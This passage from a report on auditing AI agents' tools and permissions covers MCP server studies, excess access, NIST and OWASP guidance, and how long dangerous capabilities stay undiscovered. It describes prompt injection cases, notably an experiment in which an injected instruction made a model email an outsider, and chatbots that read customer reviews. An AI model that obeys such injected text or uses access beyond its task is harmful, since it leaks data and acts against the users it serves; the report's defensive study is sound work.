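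Deleting mail has no label, because Willison's combination covers only data theft. Adding a fourth label for irreversible changes adds three pairs, one for each tool that reads untrusted content. Reviewers could then rank their findings by possible harm. *Ajar* (2026), a method for testing agents' defences, gives a weight of 1 to an unnecessary action that is reversible and affects only the user, and 27 to an irreversible one that affects someone else or moves money. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, but their order is sensible.

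Labelling tools is fairly quick, though deciding what to do about the results would take longer. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) applied almost the same three labels to 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them, which took an average of 21 seconds per tool. At that rate, the firm's 12 tools would take about four minutes and GitHub's 90 about half an hour.

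The study also shows why reviewers should label all of an integration's tools together. By running the tools, the researchers confirmed that 487 could bring in untrusted content, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two servers offered all three abilities. But based on the number of servers with each ability, ten servers chosen at random from the 1,360 would have about a 21% chance of covering all three between them. A company that reviewed the ten separately would probably find nothing alarming. Real collections aren't random, and an office assistant is more likely than most to include both mail and private files.

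### How common excess access is

Large permission surpluses are common in ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code). The 1% figure, like Security Buzz's figure for workers, does not measure how much of the unused access was unnecessary.

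The most direct evidence on AI integrations comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 254 public MCP servers that connect models to databases. *MAP* compared the permissions requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations visible in its code, sorting both into three levels: reading, changing data, and administration. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers requested full control of the database, although 31 of them only read and added records. One recommended the most powerful type of account but only read three tables of descriptive information.

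These figures are based on instructions, and a careful administrator may grant less permission than the instructions suggest. Some servers may also need more permission than their code shows, because users can later configure queries that Ma and colleagues could not count. But three levels are too coarse to show every excess. A server that reads one table but has permission to read the whole database would count as having no excess.

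*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. It measured how vulnerable website chatbots were to prompt injection, and did not compare the chatbots' permissions with their tasks. The study is therefore weaker evidence about excessive permissions than Paubox's *What are AI's excessive permissions by default?* implies by presenting it as research on that subject.

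Their results are still useful to anyone compiling an inventory. One plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 used tools that the website's developers had made, for purposes such as tracking orders. Of 100 online shops they checked, 13 had chatbots that drew on customer reviews. Any reviewer can try to instruct such a chatbot, though the shop's owner might believe that only staff can.

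### What an inventory can miss

An inventory omits any tool that nobody registers. A company can search employees' computers for such tools, but the search can miss some too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that reads the configuration files in a user's profile and therefore misses MCP servers that the user set up inside an individual project. An unregistered server can be as powerful as a registered one, because a server on an employee's computer runs with that employee's permissions.

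Entries also go out of date. Almost all programs that connect to MCP servers accept new tools automatically while running, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that the protocol can't tie a tool's description to a particular version, so a server's behavior can change after an audit. Permissions accumulate because new features request more access and, as *MCP-38* (2026) notes, nobody removes that access when old features disappear. An entry can become wrong even if nobody changes the integration, as when Google's public API keys gained access to Gemini.

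AI agents increasingly use tools that take actions rather than only read or analyse. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which the share of usage going to action-taking tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An assistant that could only read when somebody wrote its inventory entry may now be able to act.

Undocumented functions are harder to find, because a reviewer who relies on a tool's description has no reason to suspect them. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested two automatic checks on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Scanning the code and descriptions flagged two servers, while running the servers in isolation and recording their behaviour flagged all nine.

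That comparison exaggerates the advantage of running the software. The seven servers that the scan missed were written in JavaScript, which the scanner could not yet analyse. The test also included no safe servers, so a check that flagged everything would have scored nine out of nine. Five servers with quite different flaws received the same risk score. Still, descriptions are an unreliable guide. *Parasites in the Toolchain* identified 5,666 potentially risky tools from their descriptions but confirmed only 1,062 by running them, though some of the others may have lacked the accounts or data they needed to work.

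Permission names can also mislead reviewers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scale puts two permissions at the same level, although one reaches 355 endpoints (functions that a program can call) and the other only 11. An inventory that recorded only the level would make them look equally risky.

### The cost of removing access

Removing unused access can interrupt work, for example if the firm blocks the folder that its assistant needs for the yearly audit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging restrictions by the attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate requests, how much work they create for users and how much delay they add.

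A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions, meaning a set from which nothing can be removed without breaking the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found this for about 30% to 33% of the tasks it examined in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of those in Google's services. The alternative sets always allowed different operations, so a reviewer might have to decide, for example, whether unnecessary access to contacts is less dangerous than unnecessary access to calendars.

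A cautious company can suspend a permission, tell the integration's owner, and delete the permission only if nothing breaks within a year. It can also grant access temporarily. Yu and colleagues tested temporary access with a small language model in a simulated mail task. After the model sent a legitimate message, it received an injected instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs where permission to send remained in place, and in none of the three where that permission expired after each step. The model completed its legitimate work every time. But the experiment covered only one task, and the researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed. A real assistant would have to work this out itself, and mistakes would block legitimate steps.

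Another option is to leave the credential unchanged and block unnecessary operations separately. Ma and colleagues built a system that assigns each MCP server a maximum permission level and blocks any database command above it. In tests, it added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced the typical number of queries the database could handle per second by 13.6%. This avoids reorganising shared accounts, but a server with permission to read can still read the wrong table.

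### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Reviewers can use OWASP's three causes of excessive agency (functions, permissions and autonomy) as a checklist. OWASP's advice on prompt injection, as Kaya and colleagues summarise it, includes controlling privileges and isolating untrusted content. A company would need at least an informal inventory to do either, because it has to know which privileges exist and where untrusted content enters.

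The US standards agency NIST is still developing much of its guidance on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Such a system would help companies fill in the identity and owner fields in an inventory. The work continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

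NIST is also preparing security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December. Agents sometimes use access that nobody expected. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers such incidents.

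### Whether inventories shorten the undiscovered period

The available studies show that reviewers can find excess access, but not that companies then suffer fewer attacks. Dutta and Moharir came closest to testing early detection. They made 33 changes to their agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This shows that software can reliably compare two versions of a file, but because they edited the records directly, they didn't test whether anyone would update the file after a real change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations.

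To measure how inventories affect the time dangerous capabilities go undiscovered, researchers would need to compare companies with and without them, and account for companies with good inventories probably being more careful in other ways. As with bug bounties, closer checking might raise the number of recorded problems at first.

It is still plausible that inventories help. Suppose the firm reviews its inventory every 90 days, and each review has an independent chance r of revealing a dangerous capability that has appeared since. The average wait for the next review is 45 days, and each miss adds another 90, so the expected undiscovered period is

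90 × (1/r − 1/2) days.

This gives a wait of 45 days if reviews never miss the capability and 135 days if they miss it half the time, assuming no attacker finds it first. Checking the entry whenever a tool or permission changes could shorten the wait further.

The assumption that reviews are independent is optimistic, however. If the inventory has no field for credentials attached to a code environment, every review will miss them for the same reason, and reviewing more often won't help the firm find them.
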